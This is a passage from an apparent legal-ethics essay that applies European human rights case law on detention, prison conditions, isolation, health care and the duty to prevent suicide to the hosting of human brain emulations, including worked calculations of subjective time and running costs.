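*Ferreira* is also limited because it rested partly on the state's not having caused the illness. A company that destroyed a customer's brain to scan it did cause the customer's dependence on computers. Causing dependence isn't always detention, however. A surgeon whose mistake leaves a patient paralysed has not imprisoned him, but a kidnapper who breaks his victim's legs to stop him running away has, because the kidnapper uses the disability to keep his victim there and the surgeon doesn't. A company that scanned a willing customer and lets the emulation leave is closer to the surgeon, though it made no mistake. If it later refuses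 to release the file, it becomes more like the kidnapper.

### Being free to leave with nowhere to go

A host might say that its emulations are free to leave whenever they like. The European Court of Human Rights rejected a similar argument in *Amuur v. France* (1996). Police had held four Somali siblings for 20 days in the transit zone of a Paris airport and a nearby hotel, under constant watch. France argued that they were free to fly out. The Court replied that the freedom to leave a country is theoretical if no other country offering comparable protection will take the person in. Syria, where the siblings' flight had come from, accepted them only after diplomatic negotiations.

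The Court reached a different result in *Ilias and Ahmed v. Hungary* (2019). Two men from Bangladesh had spent 23 days in a fenced transit zone on Hungary's border with Serbia while the authorities processed their asylum claims. They had entered by choice and could walk back into Serbia without any direct threat to their life or health, though they would have had to abandon their claims. The Court held that Hungary had not deprived them of their liberty under Article 5, but that it had violated the Convention's ban on ill-treatment by failing to assess the risks of sending them to Serbia.

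An emulation's exit could resemble either case:

- If the host hands over a complete, current copy of the emulation's state, and another host is ready to run it, the exit is real.
- If the only other host is slower or has duller simulated surroundings, *Ilias and Ahmed* suggests that the exit is still real. The emulation would have to give something up by moving, as the two men would have done.
- If the other host would run the emulation without sight, hearing or company, the move might threaten its health, and the exit would be hard to call real.
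- If the host exports a file that nobody else can run, the exit is theoretical, as it was in *Amuur*. The emulation can leave only in the sense that its data can.

*Amuur* is probably the better general guide. The men in Hungary could walk to Serbia without asking anyone, but an emulation would always need someone to send it to another data centre and someone else to receive it, much as the Somali siblings needed an airline and a country willing to admit them.

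Even so, under *Amuur* a host wouldn't be holding its emulation in custody merely because no other host wanted it. The French police were actively confining the siblings, and the Court's point about other countries only answered France's defense that they were free to leave. A host that imposed no restrictions of its own would not need that defense.

A third possibility is that another host agrees to take the emulation but has no room yet. Two British prisoners, Christopher Stanton and Raymond Bowen, were in a similar position. They had served the minimum terms of their indeterminate sentences, which have no fixed end, and the Parole Board directed their release on condition that they lived at a designated hostel. The Board knew that the hostel had no free places, according to *Stanton and Bowen v. the United Kingdom* (2020), a statement of facts that the European Court of Human Rights sent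 to the British government. Stanton waited 118 days and Bowen waited 69, according to the Court of Appeal's judgment, published by The National Archives.

Both men lost in the English courts and went to Strasbourg (No5 Chambers, *European Court of Human Rights communicates Philip Rule’s case*, 2020). The European Court of Human Rights' *Article 5*, a running list of new cases on the right to liberty, dates the judgment to 22 September 2026. The men were plainly detained while they were in cells, so their argument was about whether a shortage of hostel beds could justify keeping them there.

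A waiting emulation's position would depend on who had made a vacancy a condition of leaving. Stanton could have slept on a friend's sofa if the law had let him, but the Board's condition and a locked door kept him in prison. An emulation whose new host is short of machines has nowhere else to run, and its present host does it a service by running it in the meantime. But if the present host will release emulations only to hosts on its own approved list, and all of those are full, then the host is keeping the emulation there through that condition. Some vetting would be sensible, given what a bad host could do, but the present host should not do it, because it loses a customer each time it approves a rival.

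In *Kolanis v The United Kingdom* (2005), a psychiatric patient stayed in hospital for another twelve months because nobody could arrange the conditions for her release. The European Court accepted the hospital's ground for keeping her but found two violations, because she could not get a court to review her continued detention promptly and could not claim compensation. By analogy, a shortage of machines might excuse a host's delay, but somebody independent should be able to check that the shortage is real and that the host is trying to end it.

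The length of a wait would also have to be measured differently. For an emulation running at 100 times biological speed, Stanton's 118 days would be more than 32 years of subjective time. With the emulation's consent, the host could spare it most of that time by slowing or pausing it. Pausing it without consent would still be detention, just as a prisoner kept unconscious is still imprisoned.

### The copy left behind

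Moving a file normally means copying it somewhere else and then deleting the original. If the file is an emulated person, the host can make the copy and keep the original.

Suppose an emulation asks to leave, and its host sends a copy to a rival host but keeps the original running to finish some work. Both instances remember asking to leave, but only the copy has left. The host can truthfully say that it complied with the request, but the original is still on its servers and has the same complaint as before.

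The host could avoid this by pausing the emulation before copying it, keeping the original paused, and deleting it only after the new host confirms that the copy runs properly. The original would then have no experience that the copy lacked, so deleting it would destroy only a redundant record. An emulation that believes its identity stays with the original might still reasonably refuse to travel this way.

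Keeping the paused original as a snapshot is risky because a former host could restart it years later, and the person who woke up would be back in the custody they had chosen to leave. A prison can't keep a copy of someone it releases. But the snapshot is also a valuable backup if the new host fails in its first week. A reasonable compromise would be for the old host to keep an encrypted snapshot for a fixed period and then delete it, with the emulation or someone it trusts holding the key.

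### What would follow if hosting were detention

Suppose a court nevertheless decided that running an emulation is detention in itself. Article 5, which the European Court of Human Rights reproduces in its guide to prisoners' rights, permits detention only in these cases:

- after conviction by a competent court;
- for disobeying a court order, or to secure a legal obligation;
- on reasonable suspicion of an offence, or to prevent an offence or an escape;
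- for a minor's educational supervision, or to bring a minor before a legal authority;
- to prevent the spread of infectious disease, or where the person is of "unsound mind", an alcoholic, a drug addict or a vagrant;
- to prevent unauthorised entry into a country, or with a view to deportation or extradition.

The list is exhaustive, and it contains no ground for detaining a law-abiding adult who needs somebody else's machine in order to exist. The detention of nearly every emulation would therefore be unlawful from the start, however well the host treated the emulation. A parliament couldn't make the detention lawful by licensing hosts, because a licence is not on the list either.

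Unsound mind is the only ground a host might try to use. In *Winterwerp v. the Netherlands* (1979) the European Court set three conditions for it. Objective medical evidence must establish a real mental disorder, the disorder must be serious enough to warrant compulsory confinement, and the confinement may last only as long as the disorder does. The Court applies these conditions strictly. The Human Rights Law Centre's *Incapacity, inhuman or degrading treatment, and the right of mentally ill persons* explains that Stanev's placement failed to meet them partly because his psychiatric report was more than two years old and in any case dealt only with his legal capacity.

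A flawed scan might leave an emulation with a genuine psychiatric illness, but psychiatrists have never examined an emulation and would have to work out what counts as good evidence of illness in one. A diagnosis would give the host a ground for running the emulation only until it recovered. The emulation would need a computer just as much after that, so hosts would have a reason to keep finding their emulations ill.

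The remedy for unlawful detention also suits emulations poorly. A court that finds a detention unlawful must order the person's release. If another host is ready to take the emulation, release means a transfer. If nobody else can run it, the host could comply only by switching it off or giving it a copy of itself on a disk, which it couldn't use. Judges faced with that choice would very probably decide that hosting isn't detention, and their rulings might be broad enough to protect hosts that do hold people against their will.

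### Borrowing the duties without the label

A legislature could instead give hosts a custodian's duties without declaring that their emulations are detained. A host would then have to protect and provide for an emulation from the moment it started running it, whether or not the emulation was free to leave. Hospitals already owe duties to patients who are not detained. The hospital in *Ferreira* had to treat its patient competently, and Melanie Rabone's hospital owed her more than that.

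The disadvantage is the loss of the safeguards that come with detention, such as the need for a lawful ground and the right to a court hearing. Three charities that intervened in the Northern Ireland case fear this kind of loss for disabled people. Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty* reports that they called the ruling "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation". Lady Hale had wanted a wide test in 2014 because she thought people who depend completely on others need occasional independent checks, even when the arrangements look kind. Emulations would especially need such checks, because mistreatment would leave no bruises for a visitor to notice.

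The same legislation could supply most of what is missing. It could require hosts to export an emulation on request in a format that other hosts can run. It could also provide for an independent visitor to ask the emulation, out of the host's hearing, whether it wants to leave, and let a court order a transfer. Legislators could adopt these measures without deciding that every emulation is in custody.

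Article 5 would still be useful against a host that could let an emulation move to a willing and competent rival but refuses. Such a host is confining someone by its own choice, without consent and usually without any ground that Article 5 permits, so a state that tolerated it might be responsible for the detention. An order for release would also make sense, because the emulation would have somewhere to go.

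## The living conditions a custodian must provide

If a legislature gave hosts a custodian's duties, it would have to decide what living conditions an emulation must have. European judges decide this for prisoners under Article 3 of the European Convention, which forbids torture and inhuman or degrading treatment. They start from a test in the European Court of Human Rights' *Kudła v. Poland* (2000).

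Andrzej Kudła complained that he had not received adequate psychiatric treatment while in custody awaiting trial in Poland. The Court found no breach of Article 3, but it set out what a state owes anyone it detains. Conditions must respect human dignity and must not cause distress or hardship beyond "the unavoidable level of suffering inherent in detention". The state must also adequately secure the detainee's health and well-being, allowing for the practical demands of imprisonment.

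A state can fail this test without intending harm. According to the European Court of Human Rights' guide to prisoners' rights, judges consider a lack of intent to humiliate but can still find a violation. This would matter for emulations, because bugs and overloaded servers would probably cause more suffering than cruelty would. The American rule from *Estelle v. Gamble* is more lenient toward the custodian because it requires deliberate indifference, which a host that never looked at its logs might plausibly deny.

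A host's duties depend largely on which hardships count as unavoidable. A prisoner must accept a locked door because the purpose of a prison is to confine people. A host has no such purpose, so it could call only technical hardships unavoidable. The first emulations might have a poor sense of touch, for example, because nobody knows how to simulate skin. Once one host had solved that problem, the others could no longer call it unavoidable, and the standard would rise with the technology, much as it does in medicine.

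### Three square metres

Dignity is hard to inspect in a prison, so the Court uses floor space per prisoner as part of its test. Its Grand Chamber settled the rules in *Muršić v. Croatia* (2016). Muršić spent 17 months in shared cells in Bjelovar Prison. On 50 of those days he had less than 3 square metres of floor space to himself, including 27 consecutive days with 2.62 square metres.

For shared cells, the Court now reasons as follows:

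- Below 3 square metres per prisoner, it strongly presumes a violation. The state can normally rebut the presumption only by showing that the shortfalls were short, occasional and minor, that the prisoner had enough freedom and activity outside the cell, and that the prison was decent in other respects.
- Between 3 and 4 square metres, it finds a violation only if other physical conditions are also bad, such as a lack of daylight, outdoor exercise or a private toilet.
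- Above 4 square metres, space is not a problem, though the other conditions still might be.

The Court ruled unanimously against Croatia on the 27 days. It ruled for Croatia by ten votes to seven on the other 23 days, which came in spells of eight days or fewer. Photographs, floor plans and other records helped to show that Muršić had two hours of outdoor exercise and three hours of free movement a day. The Court also ruled for Croatia, by thirteen votes to four, on the periods when he had between 3 and 4 square metres of space. It awarded him €1,000 in damages.

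The size of the shortfall mattered as well as its duration. The Court had earlier found no violation when a Russian prisoner spent 26 days in 2.97 square metres, but his shortfall was about half the area of a sheet of A4 paper, while Muršić's was about six sheets.

The judges knew the threshold was somewhat arbitrary. The majority said they could not reduce Article 3 to a calculation of square metres. Three dissenters wanted a threshold of 4 square metres, the minimum that Europe's anti-torture committee uses when it inspects prisons. They argued that people with only 3 square metres each constantly intrude on one another's personal space. But even the dissenters thought judges needed a clear number to start from.

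A law on emulations could borrow this structure, with a threshold, a presumption against the host when conditions fall below it, and a chance for the host to rebut that presumption. Any first thresholds would have to be provisional, though. The number used for prisons draws on decades of inspectors seeing what happens to people in crowded prisons, but nobody has observed a human emulation under any conditions. There is also no agreed ethical standard yet. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes research on brain emulation, is still developing an ethics framework for the field.

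### Computing power and somewhere to live

Computing power is the closest thing an emulation has to floor space, but the effect of a shortage would depend on how the host responded. If the host slowed the emulation and its simulated surroundings evenly, the emulation would notice nothing. If the host saved computing power by simplifying the brain model, or by updating some of its regions less often than others, the emulation might become confused, numb or ill. A host short of capacity should therefore slow the emulation before simplifying anything.

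A host can run an emulation steadily without keeping its speed constant, as long as the parts of the mind stay in step with one another and with the senses. An emulation that sees through a camera in a real street would be miserable if its server kept stalling, because the traffic would seem to jump.

No one knows how much detail is enough. The host could test an emulation's memory, reaction times, eyesight and mood soon after launch and repeat the tests at intervals. A marked decline would be a workable threshold for presuming that the host was running the emulation badly. This method would miss an emulation that was in a poor state from the start, so the host would also need to compare the first results with any recorded for the original person.

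An emulation also needs surroundings. The Council of Europe's European Prison Rules, quoted in BAILII's text of the judgment, recommend at least an hour of open-air exercise every day and that life in prison be as close as possible to the good aspects of life outside. An official commentary calls it unacceptable to keep prisoners in their cells for 23 hours a day and mentions an aim of at least eight hours out of the cell.

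A simulated park takes up no land, so a host would have less excuse than a prison for not providing one. But an unchanging park might soon become as dull as a prison yard. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, a report of a talk by Sandberg, raises the possibility that virtual worlds like the online game Second Life would be too boring for emulated laboratory animals, and a human would presumably get bored sooner.

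Nobody has measured how much variety a person needs after twenty years in simulated surroundings. The prison figures are a reasonable starting point because they are based on human beings, and an emulation would have a human mind. But they were minimums for prisoners, most of whom would eventually go home, and an emulation might live in simulated surroundings permanently.

In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively propose a more general standard, under which digital minds should spend the overwhelming majority of their subjective time above a "zero point", at which life is neither good nor bad for them, and no time far below it. This is a sensible aim, but a court could not apply it without some way to find the zero point, and Bostrom and Shulman doubt how far the concept makes sense.

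### Isolation at a thousand times normal speed

The *UN Standard Minimum Rules on the Treatment of Prisons (2015 Rev)*, usually called the Nelson Mandela Rules, set the best-known limits on isolation. They define solitary confinement as 22 hours or more a day without meaningful human contact. They prohibit prolonged solitary confinement, defined as more than 15 consecutive days, and allow shorter periods only in exceptional cases, as a last resort and with independent review.

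The Rules do not bind states, and the European Court of Human Rights tolerates far longer periods of isolation. French prisons isolated Sekour for more than four years in total while he was in custody for terrorist offences, according to the Court's running list of new cases, *Prisoners' rights*. In *Sekour v. France*, on 12 March 2026, the Court unanimously found no violation of Article 3.

The court ruled only on the two extensions of the detainee's isolation that he had properly challenged in France, but it considered the total length when judging how severe the treatment was. Both extensions followed an assessment of his own conduct, and he had access to a lawyer, a medical opinion and a judge. He gave few details of his daily conditions and did not allege complete sensory isolation or total social isolation.

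That last point would make an emulation's case much stronger than Sekour's. In *Ramirez Sanchez v. France* (2006), the Court had said that complete sensory isolation combined with total social isolation can destroy a personality, and that no security concern justifies it. A prison would need great effort to isolate someone this completely, but a host could do it by disconnecting the emulation's inputs or forgetting to connect them.

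Running speed makes any limit on isolation harder to apply. Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) describes hypothetical emulations that run at anywhere from a thousandth of human speed to a thousand times human speed. At the top speed, the 15 days of isolation that the Mandela Rules allow would pass in 15 × 24 × 60 ÷ 1,000 = 21.6 minutes of clock time, so an engineer who left an emulation running alone over lunch could exceed the limit.

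| Running speed | Clock time for 15 subjective days | Subjective time in 48 clock hours |
|---|---|---|
| One thousandth of normal | about 41 years | under 3 minutes |
| Normal | 15 days | 2 days |
| 100 times normal | 3 hours 36 minutes | 200 days |
| 1,000 times normal | 21.6 minutes | about 5½ years |

French prisoners can bring an urgent claim on which a judge must rule within 48 hours, and in *Sekour* the Court considered that fast enough for complaints about isolation. For an emulation running at 1,000 times normal speed, 48 hours would be five and a half subjective years. Daily inspections would be 2.7 subjective years apart, and an entire human lifetime could pass between monthly ones.

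A host could fix most of this quite cheaply. Its software has to track simulated time to run the model, so it could raise an alarm after a set number of subjective hours without company. If nobody responded, it could slow the emulation to normal speed. A formal complaint could also slow the emulation to normal speed until a judge had ruled, so that a two-day wait would last only two days for the emulation.

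The meter should count subjective hours as they pass rather than multiply clock time by an average or advertised speed. An emulation that runs for one hour at 1,000 times normal speed and 23 hours at normal speed accumulates 1,023 subjective hours, or almost 43 days, in one calendar day.

All of this assumes that an hour of simulated brain activity feels like an hour no matter how fast the emulation runs. Bostrom and Shulman think it does, reasoning that the same computation produces the same experience at any speed. That is plausible but hard to test, because an emulation running the same computation would give the same answer about how long it had waited, whatever the speed.

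Slow emulations also need a limit in clock time. A host that ran an emulation at a thousandth of normal speed could keep it alone for 41 years without exceeding 15 subjective days, and many of the emulation's friends would be dead by the end. The law should apply whichever limit is reached first.

### Company at a compatible speed

Under the Mandela Rules, a prisoner who gets more than two hours of meaningful human contact a day is not in solitary confinement. For an emulation running at 1,000 times normal speed, two subjective hours last 7.2 seconds. A visitor talking at 150 words a minute would say 18 words in that time, and each word would last several subjective minutes, which is too slow for a conversation.

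The host therefore has to provide companions who run at a similar speed or slow the emulation down for visits. Slowing it down is easy but may be expensive. If an emulation usually runs 1,000 times faster than a human, a one-hour visit at human speed takes away 999 hours of its own time, and a host that sells the emulation's work would lose 999 hours of labour. Such a host has a reason to discourage visits, so the emulation should have a right to them.

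If a host supplies company by copying the emulation, a court should be slow to treat the fresh copy as meaningful contact. Two instances that split a minute ago would have little to tell each other, and each could guess what the other was about to say, though they might become better company as their lives diverged. Prisoners sometimes need protection from the people they live with, and two hours a day with a bully is worse than solitude, so the court should also ask whether the emulation can choose its companions.

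### Repairing faults

Under Rule 24 of the Mandela Rules, prisoners should get the same standard of health care as people outside. The European Court of Human Rights' *Health care in prison* (2025) describes a slightly looser European standard, under which treatment must be comparable to what is available outside but need not match the best hospitals. A prison must keep full medical records and diagnose illnesses promptly and accurately. Where a condition requires it, the prison must also supervise the patient regularly and have a plan to treat the illness or stop it getting worse.

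The duty extends to fairly small things. The Court has found violations when prisons confiscated a prisoner's glasses, failed to provide dentures, or left a severely disabled man to rely on his cellmates for help. Similarly, a host should correct a fault that blurs an emulation's sight, even if the emulation can get by without reading, and shouldn't leave other emulations to look after one whose movements are failing.

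Comparable care is harder to define for an emulation, because there is no outside community to compare with. An emulation needs a programmer for symptoms that a drug might treat in a biological patient. The fairest comparison is probably with other emulations, starting with those run by the same host. If the host repairs a fault in a paying customer within an hour, it should not leave the same fault for a month in an emulation whose money has run out.

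A recent French case suggests another approach. According to Spain in English's *EU rights court rules France must compensate jailed ETA terrorist*, France had to pay €10,000 for inadequate prison care to Juan Ibon Fernández Iradi, a former military chief of the Basque group ETA who has multiple sclerosis. As Strasbourg Observers describes the judgment, most of the judges asked whether he had received the care that France's own medical experts had prescribed, rather than deciding for themselves what he needed.

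This works well when independent doctors exist. At first, the only people who could diagnose a faulty emulation might be the engineers who built it, and they would know what each repair would cost their employer. A host could then meet the French standard by prescribing very little. Outside specialists would need access to the emulation and its records, and would have to distinguish repairs from changes to the emulation's mind, which raise separate questions of consent.

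### Private thoughts

Prison law has never needed a rule about private thoughts, because guards cannot search a prisoner's memories. The closest rule it has is medical confidentiality. In *Szuluk v. the United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights stressed that prisoners who fear disclosure may withhold information about their health from a doctor or avoid treatment altogether. An emulation could not withhold such information from its host, because the host already has a complete record of its state.

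The host has to store this record but doesn't have to interpret it. Beliefs would be as hard to read as to edit. Pain, fear and arousal would be easier to recognise, and these are also the signals a host would most want for detecting faults. As a fair compromise, software could look for severe distress and report only that it had found some. Staff could then ask the emulation what was wrong, as a doctor would, and look further if it agreed or couldn't answer.

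Bostrom and Shulman suggest a way for outsiders to check a private computer without learning its secrets. A digital inspector would have full access, report any crime it found, and then discard its memory of the inspection. They also want regulators to be able to monitor thoughts in case an AI creates conscious beings inside its own mind and abuses them. An ordinary human imagination is presumably too weak to create such beings, so this risk would be a weak reason to read a human emulation's thoughts.

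A host can follow a privacy rule from the first day, because a ban on observing the emulation requires no measured minimum. A rule on sensory variety would require one, and nobody knows how much variety is enough.

### Whether an emulation can insist on real time

Gizmodo's report also mentions what it calls time-rate rights. Sandberg asked whether a human emulation has a right to live in real time so that it can interact properly with the non-digital world.

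The best argument for giving emulations a right to a minimum running speed is that slow emulations would lose touch with everyone else. A mother running at a hundredth of normal speed would see her newborn daughter turn 18 after what felt to her like about nine weeks. She could not hold a job alongside biological colleagues, follow an election or answer a court's letter before the deadline. Prisoners keep their right to family life, and a host that slowed this mother down would damage her family life even if it allowed every visit.

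The argument against it is cost. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains that an emulation running twice as fast needs about twice the computing power but roughly the same memory. In symbols, if memory costs M per clock hour, computing at normal speed costs C, and the emulation runs at s times normal speed:

cost per clock hour = M + C × s

cost per subjective hour = M ÷ s + C

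Suppose, using invented figures, that M is £1 and C is £9. The emulation then costs £10 per clock hour at normal speed, £1.90 at a tenth of normal speed and £1.09 at a hundredth. Slowing it to a tenth saves £8.10 an hour, but slowing it further to a hundredth saves only another 81 pence and removes nine-tenths of what remained of the time it experiences each year.

The cost per subjective hour, by contrast, rises from £10 to £19 and then £109, because the host has to maintain the memory for longer. Slowing an emulation down therefore makes the same amount of life more expensive, and delays both the spending and the life. The delay can matter because few companies last a century, though it might not matter to an emulation with a thousand secure years ahead of it.

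A right to always run in real time seems too strong, since an emulation might prefer to run slowly and see the future, and a poor host might not be able to afford a higher speed. It is easier to defend a right to real time on particular occasions, including family visits, court hearings, medical examinations and any decision by the host that affects the emulation and has a deadline. At other times, a host should have to justify a low speed by the money it actually saves, which would rule out the second reduction in the example above.

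An emulation might also need protection from running too fast. At 1,000 times normal speed, it would live through a human lifespan's worth of experience while its biological friends aged about a month.

### Whether pausing is a hardship

A paused emulation, like a stored snapshot, feels nothing. Bostrom and Shulman compare survival as an emulation to regaining consciousness after a coma, and the comparison fits resuming from a pause at least as well. On this view, pausing adds no distress, so it easily passes the *Kudła* test.

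People consider a coma harmful even if it is painless. If a hospital kept a healthy man unconscious for ten years, he would wake to find his children grown, his skills out of date and his wife perhaps married to somebody else. The hardship would begin when he woke, but the hospital would have caused it by keeping him asleep. A long pause would harm an emulation in the same way.

Treatment can violate Article 3 without causing suffering. In *Muršić* the Court repeated that treatment can be degrading if it shows a lack of respect for someone's dignity, or if it arouses fear or anguish capable of breaking their resistance. A host that switched an emulated person off every evening because the office was closing would be treating them like office equipment. An emulation that knew its host could pause it at any time and for any length of time might also spend much of its waking life afraid.

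The harm from a pause depends on how much time passes in the outside world while the emulation is stopped, so limits on pausing should be set in clock time. A one-second pause for maintenance is trivial at any running speed, but a month-long pause calls for a restart date and either consent or a serious reason.

A pause with no restart date starts to look like death. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* quotes Sandberg's view that death is bad partly because it stops experience and identity irreversibly. A pause is reversible as long as the emulation's file survives. But if nobody ever restarts the emulation, the host avoids having to admit a loss that is as great as if it had deleted the file.

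### Who pays for an emulation nobody can repair

Like the UN Human Rights Committee, the European Court does not accept a lack of money as an excuse for poor conditions. It expects states to organise their prisons to respect detainees' dignity "regardless of financial or logistical difficulties", and the European Prison Rules contain the same principle. By analogy, a host could not justify leaving an emulation numb or lonely by showing that it could not afford better conditions.

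Cost does influence the law earlier, when judges decide how high the minimum should be. The three dissenters in *Muršić* called it an issue "tacitly underlying" cases about prison conditions, and acknowledged that some states would need significant extra funds to provide 4 square metres. They would still have required 4, but thought the Court could give states time to adjust. Prison health care likewise has to be comparable to care outside, not the best available. A judge setting minimum conditions for emulations would surely consider the cost too.

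In the hardest case, which Sandberg described to Live Science, flawed early brain scans might lead to "brain-damaged emulations we have a duty to take care of". In a passage from the 2014 paper, quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*, he argues that if it would be wrong to pull the plug on a biological person in the same condition, it is wrong to do so to the emulation. Hosts might therefore accumulate many "patients" who use significant resources, contribute nothing to the technology and have no realistic chance of a cure.

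There is a good argument that the host should have to pay for its emulations' care whatever happens. It chose to create these people, and it could have scanned one brain and waited to see how the emulation fared before scanning another. Prison governors have much less control over their numbers because they must take whoever the courts send. Even so, Europe's anti-torture committee told Croatia that extra prison places would not solve overcrowding for good unless the country also limited how many people it imprisoned. If hosts could use poverty as a defence, it would most help those that had saved nothing for their emulations' care.

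On the other hand, a state can raise taxes or release prisoners, while a host can go bankrupt and cannot release an emulation that nobody else will take. A bankrupt host could not pay for electricity even if its duty were absolute. The money that keeps a hopelessly damaged emulation running might instead keep a healthy one running, which also has a claim to life. A strict rule could also discourage rescue, because a data centre that inherited a stranger's file would be safest legally if it never started the emulation.

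The argument for strict liability is much stronger against a laboratory that creates emulations than against a rescuer that takes one in. The fairest rule would make creators set money aside before launch, in a fund their creditors couldn't touch, so that the law dealt with the cost of care before there was anyone to suffer from it. Nobody has ever looked after an emulation, so early estimates of that cost would probably be too low, and the state might have to pay for the care of some emulations, as it does for children in orphanages.

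If money still ran short, a host should first reduce the speed at which it runs emulations. A damaged emulation running at half speed may be no worse off from day to day if its companions run at the same speed, but it would be much worse off if the host saved the same amount by simplifying its brain, ignoring its pain or leaving it alone.

Pausing an emulation in severe pain that nobody can relieve would end the suffering and keep the chance of a later repair, but Live Science reports that Sandberg was unsure whether researchers may store flawed emulations while they try to make a better version. Storage should be affordable. Bostrom and Shulman recommend that AI developers preserve the final states of their most advanced systems so that somebody could revive them later, and suggest that spending about 0.1% of the budget on this might be reasonable.

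Pausing a damaged emulation that enjoys its life, by contrast, would spare it no suffering and deprive it of years it wanted, so the only reason to do it would be to save money. Hosts would be tempted to exaggerate how much such an emulation was suffering, so an independent doctor should decide whether a pause would benefit it.

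## Preventing harm the custodian should have foreseen

Decent living conditions don't protect a prisoner from a cellmate who means to kill him, or an emulation from intruders when its host has left a server open. The European Court of Human Rights addresses dangers like these through the operational duty, which it first applied to the police and later to prisons and hospitals.

### A teacher's obsession and the test that came from it

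The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Osman v. the United Kingdom* (1998) concerned a London teacher, Paul Paget-Lewis, who became obsessed with a pupil, Ahmet Osman. In 1987 he followed Ahmet's friend home and changed his own name to Paul Ahmet Yildirim Osman. Somebody threw a brick through the Osmans' window, burst their car's tyres and jammed their front door lock with glue. The headmaster met the police several times, but the family and the government disagreed about how much he told the police. In March 1988 Paget-Lewis shot Ahmet, who survived, and killed Ahmet's father.

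The Court set out when a state is responsible for failing to prevent such a death, in a passage that the Global Health and Human Rights Database's *Osman v. United Kingdom* quotes. It has five elements:

- **Knowledge.** The authorities knew of the risk or ought to have known. The second kind is constructive knowledge, meaning what a competent authority would have realised. The British government wanted liability only for gross negligence or wilful disregard, and the Court refused.
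- **A real and immediate risk.** The risk need not be more likely than not. In Melanie Rabone's case, experts put it at about 10% on the day she died.
- **An identified person.** The risk must threaten a particular individual or individuals, not the public at large.
- **Reasonable steps.** The authorities failed to do something within their powers that might have been expected to avoid the risk.
- **No impossible burden.** Judges allow for limited resources and unpredictable people, and they expect the police to respect suspects' rights.

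The Osmans lost their right-to-life claim. They argued that the police could have searched Paget-Lewis's home or had him detained under mental health law. The European Court of Human Rights was not convinced that these steps would have stopped him, or that a court would have convicted or detained him on the available evidence.

American prisoners have to prove more than that an official should have noticed the danger. Dee Farmer, a transgender woman, alleged that another inmate had beaten and raped her within two weeks of her transfer to a men's federal penitentiary. In *Farmer v. Brennan* (1994), the US Supreme Court held that an official violates the Constitution only if he actually knows of a substantial risk of serious harm and disregards it. But a jury may infer that an official knew of an obvious risk, and an official who strongly suspects the truth can't escape liability by declining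 to check. The Court sent Farmer's case back to the lower courts, adding that her failure to warn anyone in advance did not settle it.

Emulations could rarely prove what an engineer was thinking, so *Osman* is the better model for them.

### Two suicides in prison

Mark Keenan, who had a history of paranoia, was serving four months in an English prison in 1993 when he assaulted two officers. Two weeks later, nine days before he expected to go home, the prison put him in its segregation block and added 28 days to his sentence. He hanged himself the next day. *Keenan v. the United Kingdom* (2001) was the first case in which the Court applied the duty to suicide. The Court found no breach of the right to life, because staff had moved him to the prison's hospital wing and watched him whenever he seemed suicidal, and he had given them no particular warning on the day he died.

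Joselito Renolde cut himself in a French prison on 2 July 2000, during a psychotic episode. Staff gave him several days' worth of antipsychotic drugs at a time without checking that he took them. After he attacked a guard, the prison sentenced him to 45 days in a punishment cell. He hanged himself there on 20 July, and tests showed that he hadn't been taking the drugs. According to *Article 2 Suicide* (2025), a summary by the registry of the European Court of Human Rights, *Renolde v. France* (2008) was the first case in which the Court found that a state had breached this duty to a detainee who killed himself.

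The prisons made rather similar mistakes. Each punished a mentally ill man with isolation shortly before he died. The cases differed mostly in that Renolde had recently attempted suicide and was given his drugs unsupervised, so France had a clear warning and a simple precaution to take. The Court still ruled partly against Britain, holding that Keenan's punishment and poor psychiatric care were inhuman and degrading.

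In *Haugen v. Norway* (2024), a man with known mental disorders and repeated suicidal thoughts moved from a psychiatric hospital to an ordinary prison unit, where he lost his extra supervision and killed himself two days later. The Court found a violation. A host that transfers an emulation should likewise tell the new host what it knows about the emulation's state of mind, if the emulation agrees or its life is at risk.

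### The voluntary patient at Sobral Cid

The European Court of Human Rights gives its fullest account of the duty in *Fernandes de Oliveira v. Portugal* (2019). The case concerned A.J., a 35-year-old man with a long history of mental illness and addiction to alcohol and prescription drugs. On 1 April 2000 he took an overdose after failing to renew his licence to drive heavy vehicles. The next day he entered Sobral Cid, a public psychiatric hospital in Coimbra, as a voluntary patient. It was his eighth stay. For a week staff kept him in pyjamas and forbade him to leave the building, though he walked out on the second day and went home. As he improved, they let him walk around the unfenced grounds and spend two weekends with his family.

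On the second of those weekends, at Easter, he got so drunk that his mother took him to an emergency department, which returned him to Sobral Cid. There is no record that a doctor there examined him afterwards. On 27 April the nurses thought he seemed calm. He ate a snack at about 4.45 p.m., left the grounds in his pyjamas, and at 5.37 p.m. jumped in front of a train. At dinner, around 7 p.m., staff noticed that he was missing.

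His mother sued the hospital, arguing that it should have had a fence and a better way of checking on patients. She lost in Portugal. Seven judges in Strasbourg then ruled unanimously for her, but the government took the case to the Grand Chamber, a panel of 17.

The Grand Chamber held for the first time that the duty covers voluntary psychiatric patients, reasoning much as the British judges had in Melanie Rabone's case. It added that judges may apply a stricter standard when a court has ordered the patient into hospital.

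But it found that Portugal had not breached the duty. The judges considered five warning signs from earlier cases: a history of mental illness, its gravity, previous attempts, suicidal thoughts or threats, and visible distress. The first three were present in A.J.'s case. On the other two, the judges accepted the Portuguese courts' findings that he had shown no suicidal thoughts since his admission, that the Easter drinking was reckless and not a suicide attempt, and that he had seemed well in his last days. The hospital therefore had no reason to know of an *immediate* risk, and the judges didn't need to consider what else it could have done. The mother won only on delay, receiving €10,000 because the Portuguese courts had taken more than eleven years.

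Judge Pinto de Albuquerque of Portugal dissented, joined by Judge Harutyunyan. He asked why a suicide attempt 18 days before death had put France on notice, but one 26 days before death, followed by a dangerous drinking episode, had not put Portugal on notice. The hospital's notes had a 16-hour gap, and the judge believed that A.J. had gone more than a day without medication. A.J. was properly diagnosed only after death, so in the judge's view the state was using its own failure as an excuse.

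That last criticism seems right. "Ought to have known" must include what a routine examination would have revealed, or a custodian could protect itself by not examining anyone. It is less clear that an examination would have saved A.J. The psychiatrist the Portuguese court consulted thought suicide was a serious possibility throughout and "hardly avoidable".

### Cellmates and castes

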